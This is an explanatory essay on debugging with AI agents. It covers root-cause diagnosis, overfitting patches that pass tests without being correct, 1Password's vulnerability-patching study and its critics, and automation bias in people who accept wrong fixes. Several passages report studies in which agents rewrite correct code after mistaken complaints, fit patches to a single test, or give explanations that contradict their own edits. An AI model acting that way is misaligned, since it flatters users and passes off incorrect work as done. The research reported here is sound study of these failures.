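Shrinking removes everything that isn't needed to reproduce the failure. Someone could have run Vendetect on older versions of the repository. If the crash begins at some commit and persists in every later one, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range finds that commit among 1,000 in about ten runs. In this case, that commit would have added the second of the two files with colliding names. The person wouldn't have needed to understand Vendetect to notice something odd about that file.

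People and models are most likely to skip the step of considering a rival cause. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the faulty code behind 120 real bugs in distributed systems, programs that run across many machines. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Agents repeatedly committed early to a plausible explanation close to the symptom and rarely recovered if the real cause was elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models, found 86.1% of the files containing the cause but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code.

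The reports encourage this mistake. Only 45 of the 120 bugs came with a usable crash trace. The fault was at the crash site in just 13 of those, and in a different component in 26. The benchmark favours hard bugs in very large systems, so the figures would probably be less extreme for an ordinary application. They are still a reason to include at least one rival explanation outside the code the trace points to. The input, the operating system and recent configuration changes are good places to start.

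*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* describes an agent that considers several hypotheses during its search. The idea comes from human experts, who typically consider several possible causes and drop those that the evidence contradicts. A model can also suggest alternative causes, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't mention the first diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues found that even a leading agent gave inconsistent diagnoses for 19% of the bugs when they ran it repeatedly. Although this inconsistency is a nuisance in a tool, it is useful to someone who wants a second hypothesis.

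*PracRepair* (2026), a repair system modelled on human debugging, offers a convenient form for the written record. The model has to state the faulty behaviour, the supporting evidence, the suspected root cause and the suggested change before it produces a patch. A person can add two lines, one for the rival cause and one for the observation that would distinguish it from the suspected cause. Writing down the expected result before the test matters because almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

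For Vendetect, the possible observations look like this:

| Observation | If deep recursion is the cause | If Git fails on this repository |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest depth the function reaches | Close to Python's limit, normally 1,000 calls | A few levels |
| Error that accompanies the trace | Python reports too much recursion | Git reports a problem |
| Same Git operation, run by hand | Succeeds | Fails in the same way |
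| Same repository on Linux | Still crashes | May work |
| Crash after replacing the recursion with a loop | Stops | May stop too |

Claude's patch amounted to the test in the last row, the only one in the table that can't separate the two causes. Logging the depth takes only a few lines in a scratch copy. The function receives a counter, adds one each time it calls itself, and prints the value. If the largest value had been three or four, the newcomer could have ruled out the diagnosis before anyone rewrote any code. They wouldn't have needed to know why Git's structure keeps the recursion shallow, only that it was shallow when the program crashed.

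Bayes' rule shows that the log is much stronger evidence about the diagnosis than the fact that the crash stopped. Suppose someone is 80% sure that deep recursion is to blame. If a patch based on a wrong diagnosis would have stopped the crash 90% of the time anyway, seeing it stop raises their confidence to only about 82%. Suppose also that the log would show a shallow depth 95% of the time if the cause were something else, and 1% of the time if it were deep recursion, perhaps because the log line was in the wrong place. A shallow reading then cuts their confidence from 80% to about 4%.

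The observation has to come before the edit partly because the edit can destroy the evidence. Once a loop has replaced the recursion, there is no recursion depth left to log. Agents also tend to settle on a remedy early. Within the first tenth of the run, 30 to 49 of each model's 100 runs in Wang and colleagues' study contained a claim about how a fix would work. One model chose its remedy in the first of 63 steps, before running any commands.

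Telling the agent to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested instructions intended to make agents settle what a task meant before editing anything. The share of tasks resolved hardly changed, from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. An agent can add the log line and run the program, but the person should choose, or at least approve, what to observe and read the output themselves.

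### Fixing what isn't broken

Sometimes the failure can't be reproduced because the bug has already been fixed. Agents are bad at noticing this. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 bug reports, applied the developers' fix for each, and then gave agents the reports and the fixed code. The agents should have changed nothing except perhaps tests and documentation. Across five models, the agents made needless changes to working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

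Asking the agents to reproduce the bug first didn't help by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone 65.0% of the time without the instruction and 65.5% with it, while GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 60.5% to 47.5%. When the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable, the rates rose to 80.5% and 88.5%, respectively. Having GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

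Permission to do nothing made both models more likely to leave a partly fixed fault in place. On 150 tasks where a weaker model had left a wrong patch in the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nothing 70.7% of the time with the plain bug report and 81.3% of the time with the added permission. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Someone who gives an agent this permission should therefore run the reproduction themselves before concluding that nothing is wrong.

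People can also cause needless fixes by complaining about code that works. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents edited source files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model, and sometimes caused regressions. When the agents had to record, before replying, which claims they had tested, the range fell to 23%–50%. They could then ask for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting code that passed, and they still revised their work after all 11 valid bug reports. Newcomers are especially likely to make mistaken complaints because they may not know what the program is supposed to do. Giving the agent the input, the actual output and the expected output is safer than saying that something still looks wrong.

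Asking a model to keep looking for bugs until it finds none is riskier still. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, tested this on short C++ programs submitted to 20 programming-contest problems. The two models saw only the current code each time, with no record of earlier edits and no test results. Both regularly reported bugs in programs that had none.

The researchers measured a repair rate, the chance that one round turns a wrong program into a right one, and a damage rate, the chance of the reverse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time to programs that started out correct, the damage rate was 29.3% per round and the repair rate was 6.2%. For programs that started out wrong, the damage rate was 26.1% and the repair rate was 2.3%. Rewriting the whole file each time was less harmful, and for programs that started out wrong, the repair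 rate was slightly higher than the damage rate, at 10.1% against 7.3%.

These rates show when another unguided round is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the code is already right, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. A round makes the code more likely to be right only if

(1 − p)α > pβ, which is the same as p < α / (α + β).

With the rates for single edits to programs that started out wrong, the threshold is about 8%, so another round does more harm than good unless the user is over 92% sure that the code is wrong. With whole-file rewrites, the threshold is 58%. These numbers apply only to this setting, and better models surely have better ones. But a user who has just watched a reproduction test fail knows that p is close to zero, unlike one who has merely asked whether there are any more bugs.

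Many of the runs ended in a cycle of making and undoing the same edits. In one, Gemini argued from where a loop stopped that the length of a domain name should be `l - k + 1`, but its edit changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`. In the next round, it cited the same loop to argue against `l - k + 1`, but its edit restored that expression. Each edit contradicted its own explanation. Cycles were much more common with single edits than with whole-file rewrites.

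Wang-Lin and colleagues studied only two models, both small and dated, and gave them no tests to run. In everyday use, their setup most resembles a person who opens a new chat each time, pastes in the current file and accepts whatever comes back. A late-2026 agent that can run a program and remember its earlier edits should do far better.

### When the first fix fails

If the error is still there after the patch, the diagnosis is probably wrong, but the program may also have a second fault that causes the same symptom. In 129 of Wang and colleagues' replays, the correction removed a real defect but the test results didn't improve, partly because other defects remained. After a failed fix, it is reasonable to keep the change only if a separate observation shows that it fixed something, and to put it in its own commit.

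Otherwise the patch should come out before the next attempt, even though it might be helping. If it stays in, whoever diagnoses the fault next has to explain a program that nobody else has ever run. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the tasks with a weaker model's wrong patch still in the code, compared with 27.3% of the same tasks on the original code. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3% instead of 24.4%. Much of the drop came from agents concluding that there was nothing left to do, so an agent told that the error was still there might have done better.

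The next choice is between asking for another repair and starting afresh. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared the two with a control borrowed from medical trials. The experiment took short Python programs that three models had got wrong and gave each program 16 attempts of three kinds:

- The model wrote a new solution from the original problem, without seeing the failed one.
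- The model rewrote only the lines that the failing tests most strongly implicated.
- The model rewrote an equally long stretch chosen at random, which served as the placebo.

Fresh attempts succeeded 10.1% of the time, targeted rewrites about 4.4%, and random rewrites 1.1%. Knowing the location may therefore have helped a little, although the difference between targeted and random rewrites wasn't significant for any single model. A targeted rewrite used about one seventeenth as much generated text as a fresh attempt, but 16 targeted rewrites together solved only 6.8% of the programs, fewer than a single fresh attempt.

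The main reason seems to be that the surrounding code led the models to repeat their original answer. In 48.9% of the targeted attempts, they wrote exactly the lines that had just been removed. Discarding those attempts narrowed the gap but didn't close it (8.5% against 11.3%). Letting the models rewrite a few more lines didn't close it either. A fourth model showed the same pattern more strongly, but Gemma 4, one of the original three, didn't show it.

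The experiment tested single functions and classes, using models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by late-2026 standards. To get enough cases, it also had to use hidden tests that a developer wouldn't have, because the ordinary tests exposed a usable failure in only 9.0% of the 488 wrong programs, and 212 programs passed all of them. Jha also cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which targeted intervention in systems of several cooperating models repaired 20.15% of failures and unguided reruns repaired 6.90%. Nobody can rewrite a whole unfamiliar system from its specification, so a fresh attempt there means diagnosing the original code again from scratch.

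Jha's result seems to conflict with the replays, in which a small revision fixed the linked defect 89.0% of the time. The results probably differ because the models were told different things. In the replays, they received the correct version of a fact they had got wrong. In Jha's experiment, they were shown where to edit but not what was wrong there. It therefore makes sense to ask for a revision when an observation has produced a new fact to pass on, but a fresh start looks better when all anyone has learned is that the patch didn't work.

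A fresh start should carry over the evidence and leave out the failed diagnosis. In a pilot on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues gave a repair agent a good diagnosis, a poor one or none. The agent edited the right block of code in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with none and 0% with a poor one. Six bugs are far too few to show that a poor diagnosis is worse than none, but the result is what one would expect if agents follow the guidance they are given.

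### When to revert and when to stop

The most useful principle for deciding which changes to keep comes from research on a related problem. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) had models translate written problems into formal descriptions for an automatic solver. When a model criticised and rewrote these descriptions using only its own judgement, it broke 11.8% of the ones that had been correct. An alternative method, which ran fixed, automatic checks and kept a rewrite only if the weighted count of errors fell, broke 1.3%. This method also could not return to an earlier version, because every accepted change lowered the count.

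Programs rarely come with such a complete set of checks, but a reproduction test, the existing test suite and one normal run with known output make a workable substitute. Together with the other evidence, this suggests the following rules:

- Don't patch a failure that nobody can reproduce. Add logging and wait for it to happen again.
- Before each attempt, decide which result has to improve. Revert the patch if that result doesn't improve, or if anything that used to work now fails.
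- Revert a patch that removes the error but also changes the output in a way the explanation didn't predict. Vendetect's empty report was a change of this kind.
- Start each new attempt from the original code, plus any change that has separately proved its worth.
- When an observation refutes the diagnosis, open a new conversation and supply the observation without the old explanation.
- Once the reproduction test passes and the observation has favoured the diagnosis over its rival, stop asking for further fixes. Reopen the question only with a specific case that fails.
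- Stop if an edit restores something that an earlier edit removed.
- After two or three refuted diagnoses, take the smallest failing case and the list of excluded causes to someone who knows the system. No experiment sets this number, but by then the missing fact may well be one that the code doesn't contain.

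## Telling a correct patch from one that only passes the tests

A patch that passes all the available tests is plausible but not necessarily correct, because those tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A failure in a sound test does show that the patch is wrong.

### A patch that turns a lost sensor into 0 degrees

Suppose a building's heating controller relies on this Python function:

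```python
def average_temperature(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

One night the controller crashes, because the list of readings is empty and the function divides by zero. Someone pastes the error into a model, which suggests two more lines:

```python
def average_temperature(readings):
    if not readings:
        return 0
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

A new test gives the function an empty list and checks that it doesn't crash. The test failed before the patch and passes now. The older tests pass too, since they all use lists with numbers in them.

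The root cause is that the controller lost its feed from the sensors, which left the list empty. The patch leaves the feed down and stops the crash that had alerted somebody to the problem. The controller now receives an average of 0 degrees and treats it as a real temperature, so it turns the heating on and leaves it on however warm the building gets.

A correct repair would restore the feed and signal missing readings in a way the controller can't mistake for a temperature. For example, the function could raise a specific error, and the controller could respond by switching to a safe setting and sending an alert. Somebody who knows the building has to choose the safe setting, because turning the heating off might let the pipes freeze.

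You can't tell from the function alone that 0 is a bad answer, because that depends on what the rest of the program does with the number. If the list held the discounts on a customer's orders, 0 might be right for a customer with no orders. More tests of the function with empty lists wouldn't reveal the problem, and if the model wrote a test requiring the answer to be 0, that test would later fail on a correct patch.

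### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction became prominent in research on automated program repair, which tries to generate patches without a programmer. Early repair tools made many small changes to a program, ran its tests after each one, and kept any version that passed. The developers of GenProg, the best known of these tools, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only 2 of the 55 bugs. Most of the patches they examined, from GenProg and two similar tools, had been counted as passing only because of errors in the scripts that ran the tests. The great majority simply deleted functionality, which is an easy way to pass a test that only checks for a failure.

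*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year by Smith, Barr and colleagues, graded patches with a second set of tests that the repair tools hadn't used. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break an unseen test as to fix one. Patches by novice programmers had the same weakness. Researchers call this overfitting because the patch fits the available tests better than it fits the intended behaviour.

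*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) lists three usual grounds for calling a patch correct or incorrect: it matches the developers' fix, it fails a test, or a person has reviewed it. Someone debugging a live fault has no developers' fix to compare with, and a test can only show that a patch is wrong. If two patches pass, running more tests may eliminate one but can't show that the other is correct. It is more useful to find an input on which the two patches give different results and ask someone who knows the system which result is correct.

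### The kinds of wrong repair

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, classified the mistakes that more recent models make. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 real bugs in Java projects. With only those functions, the models produced plausible patches for 21.0% to 26.3% of the bugs. That share was highest, at 37.0% to 55.9%, when the models were also given the failing tests and had to predict which lines those tests would execute.

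Two of the researchers then compared 812 sampled repairs with the developers' fixes and judged 72.7% of them to be wrong. The study calls all of these "hallucinations", a broad use of the word that includes code that doesn't compile. Added up over the three models, the wrong repairs were of these kinds:

| Kind of wrong repair | Number |
|---|---|
| Changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug | 271 |
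| Changed the relevant code but took the wrong approach | 109 |
| Didn't compile | 90 |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 52 |
| Used a wrong boundary check or similar condition | 20 |
| Misused an existing function | 15 |
| Added conditions that the fix didn't need | 14 |
| Fitted the patch to one test | 12 |
| Other | 7 |

By far the most common error was mistaking the cause of the bug, even though the models had received only functions that the developers had changed in their own fixes.

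The less common kinds are easier to overlook, because the patch is in the right place and does something useful. A bug in Jackson, a Java library for handling data, affected two ways an empty value could arrive, and Claude's patch fixed only one. In the Closure compiler for JavaScript, the developers loosened the condition for removing a certain kind of statement, while Claude dropped the condition.

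The closest match to the heating example comes from the charting library JFreeChart, which failed when it copied an empty series of data. The developers rewrote the copy method so it properly duplicated the underlying data. Claude added a special case for an empty series and left the rest of the method alone. That patch passed every test the developers had written.

About 16% of the 590 wrong repairs, or roughly 97, passed all the tests. The other 222 repairs in the sample were right and also passed. So about 30% of the repairs that passed were wrong, even though the developers had written the tests themselves, with knowledge of the bug.

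The figure is only a rough guide to current practice. The models had one attempt each and couldn't run anything or look at the rest of the project, while a late-2026 coding agent can do both. On the other hand, the bugs come from a public collection that dates from 2014, so the models may have seen some of the fixes during training.

### 1Password's experiment with six vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested agents on harder faults and gave them much more freedom to explore. The company, which makes a password manager, chose six security vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. Each complete fix involved several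 files, functions or routes through the code.

The two models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both in versions with fewer restrictions on security work. For each vulnerability, the researchers gave each model nine prompts in three working environments and ran every combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches in total. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, and analysed the remaining 6,080.

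On average, 26.0% of the patches fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered. Another 20.1% fixed it but also changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Results varied widely between the six vulnerabilities, so the averages don't give the success rate for any one program.

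More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, text from a user could reach a component that evaluates expressions, and an attacker could use this to run code. Both models often blocked certain characters, which stopped the example attack but left the dangerous component reachable by other input. The correct fix was to use a restricted evaluator. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 17% of patches fixed the problem robustly.

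The clean-fix rate was 31% when the prompt included carefully checked information about the cause and the fix, and 15% when that information was wrong. A newcomer who confidently passes on a mistaken diagnosis may therefore make a good patch much less likely.

#### How far to trust the figures

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used the models under test to grade the patches. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh conversation, the other model also graded it, and the reported results average the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that the paper itself admits these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time.

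Some of the mistakes made the models look better than they were. The Linux developers' first fix for one of the vulnerabilities contained a small counting error. They corrected it in their next commit, but the graders used the first version as their reference answer. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of 783 patches for this vulnerability repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had moved the fault elsewhere.

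Other choices probably made the models look worse. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a critical review by Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and that the agents ran at default reasoning settings. In that review, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied attack, but Trail of Bits warned that a patch that blocks one attack may not fully repair the vulnerability.

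Trail of Bits isn't a neutral party. It was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the study criticised, and it had previously employed all three of the study's authors, as Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, separately faults the study for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

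The sources also disagree about the fix rate with correct guidance. flyingpenguin cites 65.0% from the August paper, while 1Password now gives 31%. The two figures may use different definitions of success or different sets of prompts. Both sources give about 15% for wrong guidance, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports an overall success rate of 47%, close to the 46.1% that fixed the vulnerability with or without other changes. It also notes that the study left out newer models.

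Patches from the same experiment succeeded 86% of the time at stopping the known attack, 46% at removing the vulnerability, and 26% at removing it without harming anything else. The first figure comes from only about half of the patches, but the gap still illustrates how a patch can appear to work while leaving the vulnerability in place or harming something else.

The study has no human comparison group, and the Linux developers' faulty first fix suggests that people would have made mistakes on these problems too. PatchBench, a broader set of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, probably gives a fairer idea of what agents could do in 2026. Wheeler reports that the best agent correctly fixed 59% of PatchBench's 213 tasks, and that all the agents failed on the same 67.

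1Password updated its publication on October 26, 2026, without Keith Hoodlet, one of the three original authors. The company now acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and says the next step is to study stronger verification. It had asked the models' developers for comments and published Anthropic's. Anthropic said that models now generate patches faster than anyone can verify them, that verification should rely more on running the code than on reading it, and that experts should still make the final judgement.

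An attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was correct. Mierczuk and colleagues, in a passage Wheeler quotes, argue that judging a complex security patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, a newcomer can't expect to confirm that a patch is correct by reading it carefully, and has more reason to run checks that could expose a mistake.

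### What a passing test proves

The chance that a passing patch is correct depends on what share of all the patches are correct and how many wrong ones also pass. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct, and all 60 pass the tests, along with 15 of the 40 wrong ones. A passing patch then has an 80% chance of being correct (60 of 75). If better-targeted tests reduce the number of wrong patches that pass to 4, the chance rises to about 94% (60 of 64).

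More generally, let r be the share of patches that are right and w the share of wrong patches that pass. If every right patch passes,

P(right | passes) = r / (r + (1 − r)w).

A patch that passes the same tests is much less likely to be correct when the fault is harder. The table repeats the calculation with 26 correct patches in 100, as in 1Password's experiment, assuming that the same proportion of wrong patches pass the tests as before.

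| Patches and tests | Right | Wrong but passing | Chance that a passing patch is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier faults, ordinary tests | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| Easier faults, targeted tests | 60 | 4 | 94% |
| Harder faults, ordinary tests | 26 | 28 | 48% |
| Harder faults, targeted tests | 26 | 7 | 79% |

Nobody knows these numbers for the particular fault they are debugging, but the calculation shows where effort helps. Once the patch is written, a person can do little about r except ask for a better patch, but they can lower w by choosing tests that a wrong patch would probably fail.

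They can also raise w by accident if they let the agent edit until every test passes. It helps to withhold at least one check from the agent, as Smith and colleagues did, and run it only when the agent has finished.

Running the tests can also fail a correct patch. Nafis found an archive that recorded many exact copies of the developers' own fixes as failures, though all of them should have passed. On one set of bugs, this happened to 33.5% of the copies that GPT-4 had produced and 2.5% of those from another model. The system that ran the tests was at fault. Most other recorded failures were real. Of 152 that gave a clear result when Nafis reran them, 147 failed again. Before discarding a patch that looked good, it is worth rerunning the failed test and checking whether it also fails on the original code.

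### Tests that a wrong patch would fail

Before relying on a reproduction test, a person should watch it fail on the original code for the expected reason. This step is easy to skip when a model supplies the patch and the test together, since everything passes straight away.

Cai and colleagues asked their three models to write such tests. Only 30.5% to 48.4% of the tests, depending on the model, failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fixed version. They found problems with 185 of the tests they examined by hand. Of these, 64 didn't compile and 56 passed even with the bug present, usually because they left out a condition needed to trigger it. Running each test on the original code would have exposed these 120.

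Most of the other tests failed on the developers' fixed version, often because the model expected the wrong output. Nine of these passed on the model's own patch, so a wrong patch and a wrong test appeared to confirm each other. Someone who has only the model's patch can't discover this by running the code. The expected result has to come from another source, such as the documentation, an older version that worked, or a person who knows what the program is for.

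Next come tests of neighbouring behaviour, meaning cases close to the failing one that the patch might also affect. The kinds of wrong repair suggest where to look:

- For a possible partial fix, trigger the fault by every route that leads to the code. Chrome and Jackson patches that handled only the reported route would be at risk here.
- For a changed condition, try values just below, exactly at and just above the boundary, including one that the new condition should still reject.
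- For a special case, use an input that is slightly different from the one in the bug report. An empty series is the obvious test for the JFreeChart patch, but copying a full series and then changing the original would test whether the copy is really independent.

The useful test for the heating controller cuts off the sensor feed and checks what the controller does with the heating, rather than checking the averaging function. The patch that returns 0 fails this test. Someone could write the test without understanding the code, as long as they knew that a lost sensor shouldn't start the boiler.

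### Comparing outputs before and after

Someone who doesn't know a program's correct outputs can still check which outputs a patch changes. They save the original program's outputs on ordinary inputs, run the patched program on the same inputs, and compare the results. Before comparing, they should write down which outputs they expect to differ. If the patch is meant to affect only empty lists, a changed output for a non-empty list is a regression or a sign that the explanation of the patch was incomplete.

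This would have caught the Vendetect rewrite, which returned nothing even for repositories where the old version had found matches. For the heating controller, replaying a month of sensor data would give identical averages except in periods with no readings, where the patched code would return 0 instead of crashing, and a row of zeros in July is easy to notice.

Meta built a more thorough version of this comparison into AutoPatchBench, a set of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs found by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until something breaks. In a trial on 113 of the simpler cases, models could revise a patch until the program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input. Meta then fuzzed each patch that passed both checks for ten more minutes, and compared the values inside the program after the patched code had run with those produced by the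 developers' fix.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 61.1% of the cases yielded a patch that stopped the crash, but only 5.3% yielded one that also passed the later checks. The other models' rates fell from around 60% to between 5% and 11%. These are old models, and the patch generator let them change only one function, so the success rates are a poor guide to late 2026, but the size of the drop is more informative. In October 2026, Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reported that patching tools can still stop a crash without fixing the bug and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

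Security experts also reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted only 5. All 5 passed the comparison of program values, as did 7 of the 39 wrong patches. The other 32 failed it. Only 11% of the patches that passed the fuzzing were therefore correct, compared with 42% of those that also passed the comparison. The comparison was very useful, but most of the patches that passed it were still wrong because so few of the original 44 were correct.

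Meta could compare a patch against a known fix, which a person debugging a new fault doesn't have. Comparing with the unpatched program is a weaker check, because the old behaviour is wrong on the inputs that matter most. That person can still use Meta's method for handling outputs that differ between runs for harmless reasons, such as the time of day. Meta ran each input three times and ignored values that varied on their own.

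### Proof

All of these checks depend on particular inputs. A program prover instead tries to show mathematically that the code meets a written specification for every permitted input.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs. The study is unusual because a prover judged each fix, rather than tests or anyone's opinion. The programs were in Eiffel, a language in which programmers can write specifications called contracts alongside the code. A contract states what must be true before a routine runs, what the routine guarantees afterwards, and what must always hold for the data. After each attempted fix, the participant ran the prover, which either verified the program or listed the conditions it couldn't prove.

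The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to work with or without GPT-4o mini. Ten used the model and fifteen worked without it, after four people in the AI group did not take part. Those without the model solved more tasks correctly overall and submitted fewer wrong solutions. The model seemed to help a little on the easier tasks, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one. It helped beginners, and people who knew Eiffel well also seemed to benefit from it, but experienced programmers generally did better without it.

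The trial is poor evidence about whether AI helps with debugging today, because the groups were so small that the researchers declined to do a detailed statistical analysis, and GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models. It is more useful for showing how people behave when a prover catches every wrong fix. Some programmers fell into what the researchers call a hallucination loop, in which the model suggested a plausible fix, the prover failed to verify it, and the programmer kept trying variations on an idea that had no basis. They lost time, but they knew they didn't have a solution. If they had checked their fixes with only a few tests instead, one of those variations might have passed.

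Half of the participants who could use the model never pasted in its code, and only one pasted answer became part of a final version. The most successful approach was to give the model both the code and the prover's output, then judge and adapt each suggestion. The researchers recommend asking the model to list what it changed from the previous version, which makes unwanted changes easier to spot.

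A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. In one of the nine tasks, the fault was in the contract itself. It allowed a routine for setting a clock to accept 24 as an hour, while another part of the contract required hours below 24. The prover could detect the error because the two parts disagreed. If both had allowed 24, it would have verified code that could set the hour to 24.

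In the heating example, if the contract for `average_temperature` requires at least one reading, a prover will reject any caller that might supply none, which directs attention to the controller and its lost feed. But if someone writes a contract that specifies 0 for an empty list, the prover will verify the bad patch. Most existing software has no contracts, and adding them to an unfamiliar system means working out what the system is supposed to do. That may be worth the trouble for a small function where a mistake would be serious. Elsewhere, a newcomer can usually manage only a few targeted tests and a comparison of old and new outputs.

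## Why people accept wrong fixes

Many of the checks described so far take only a few minutes, and a beginner could run most of them. People often skip them, or run one that couldn't have exposed the mistake, and then feel sure of the result. Researchers studied similar behaviour in pilots and other operators of automated systems long before language models could write code.

### Wrong advice and misleading silence

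Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, where they act on a tool's wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that imperfect decision aids cause both. They found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

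A suggested patch can lead people to make both errors at once. Applying Claude's rewrite of Vendetect because the explanation sounded right would have been an error of commission, and assuming that a patch broke nothing else because no test failed is an error of omission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experiments in aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors, and that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Labelling data is very different from debugging, but the result suggests that people accept wrong suggestions partly to avoid effort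 and partly because they trust AI too much.

A bad patch can leave people worse off than no patch. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues had 95 people fix bugs with either the location of the fault or a machine-generated patch. Good patches helped, especially with difficult bugs, but people given bad patches produced fewer correct fixes than those given only the location. The patches came from repair tools that predate language models.

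Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found something similar for security in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* People with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant is obsolete, so the experiment is weak evidence about the security of current models' code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) still cites it as evidence of misplaced trust, and notes that little is known about how long-term use affects experienced engineers' ability to audit security-critical code.

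### What happened to 71 silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) recorded what people did between receiving wrong code and accepting it. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Participants had a full list of requirements and could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of supplied checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality.

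The researchers controlled what the agent first produced. Each participant met every condition twice:

| Condition | Agent's code | Supplied checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Breaks a written requirement | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that points out the problem |

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (one other had none) and handed in defective code in the remaining 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

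Few of these people had simply glanced at the code and moved on. The researchers traced how far each case got:

| Stage | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without this kind of targeted checking.

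In six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the supplied checks alone. In 23, they did only generic extra checking, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five, they had output that revealed the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The first two groups make up about two-thirds of the failures (29 of 43), and in those cases nobody checked anything relevant.

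One task asked for members' account totals, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't, although it would be relevant to the requirements. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed it in 9 of 12 cases.

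In another task, the code had to merge overlapping class times, but it used `<=` instead of `<`, so it also merged two classes when one started exactly as the other ended. Only 1 of 12 participants (8%) fixed this bug, compared with a 75% success rate on the first task. Yet their average confidence was only slightly lower, at 4.08 compared with 4.50.

### Skill, time and feeling thorough

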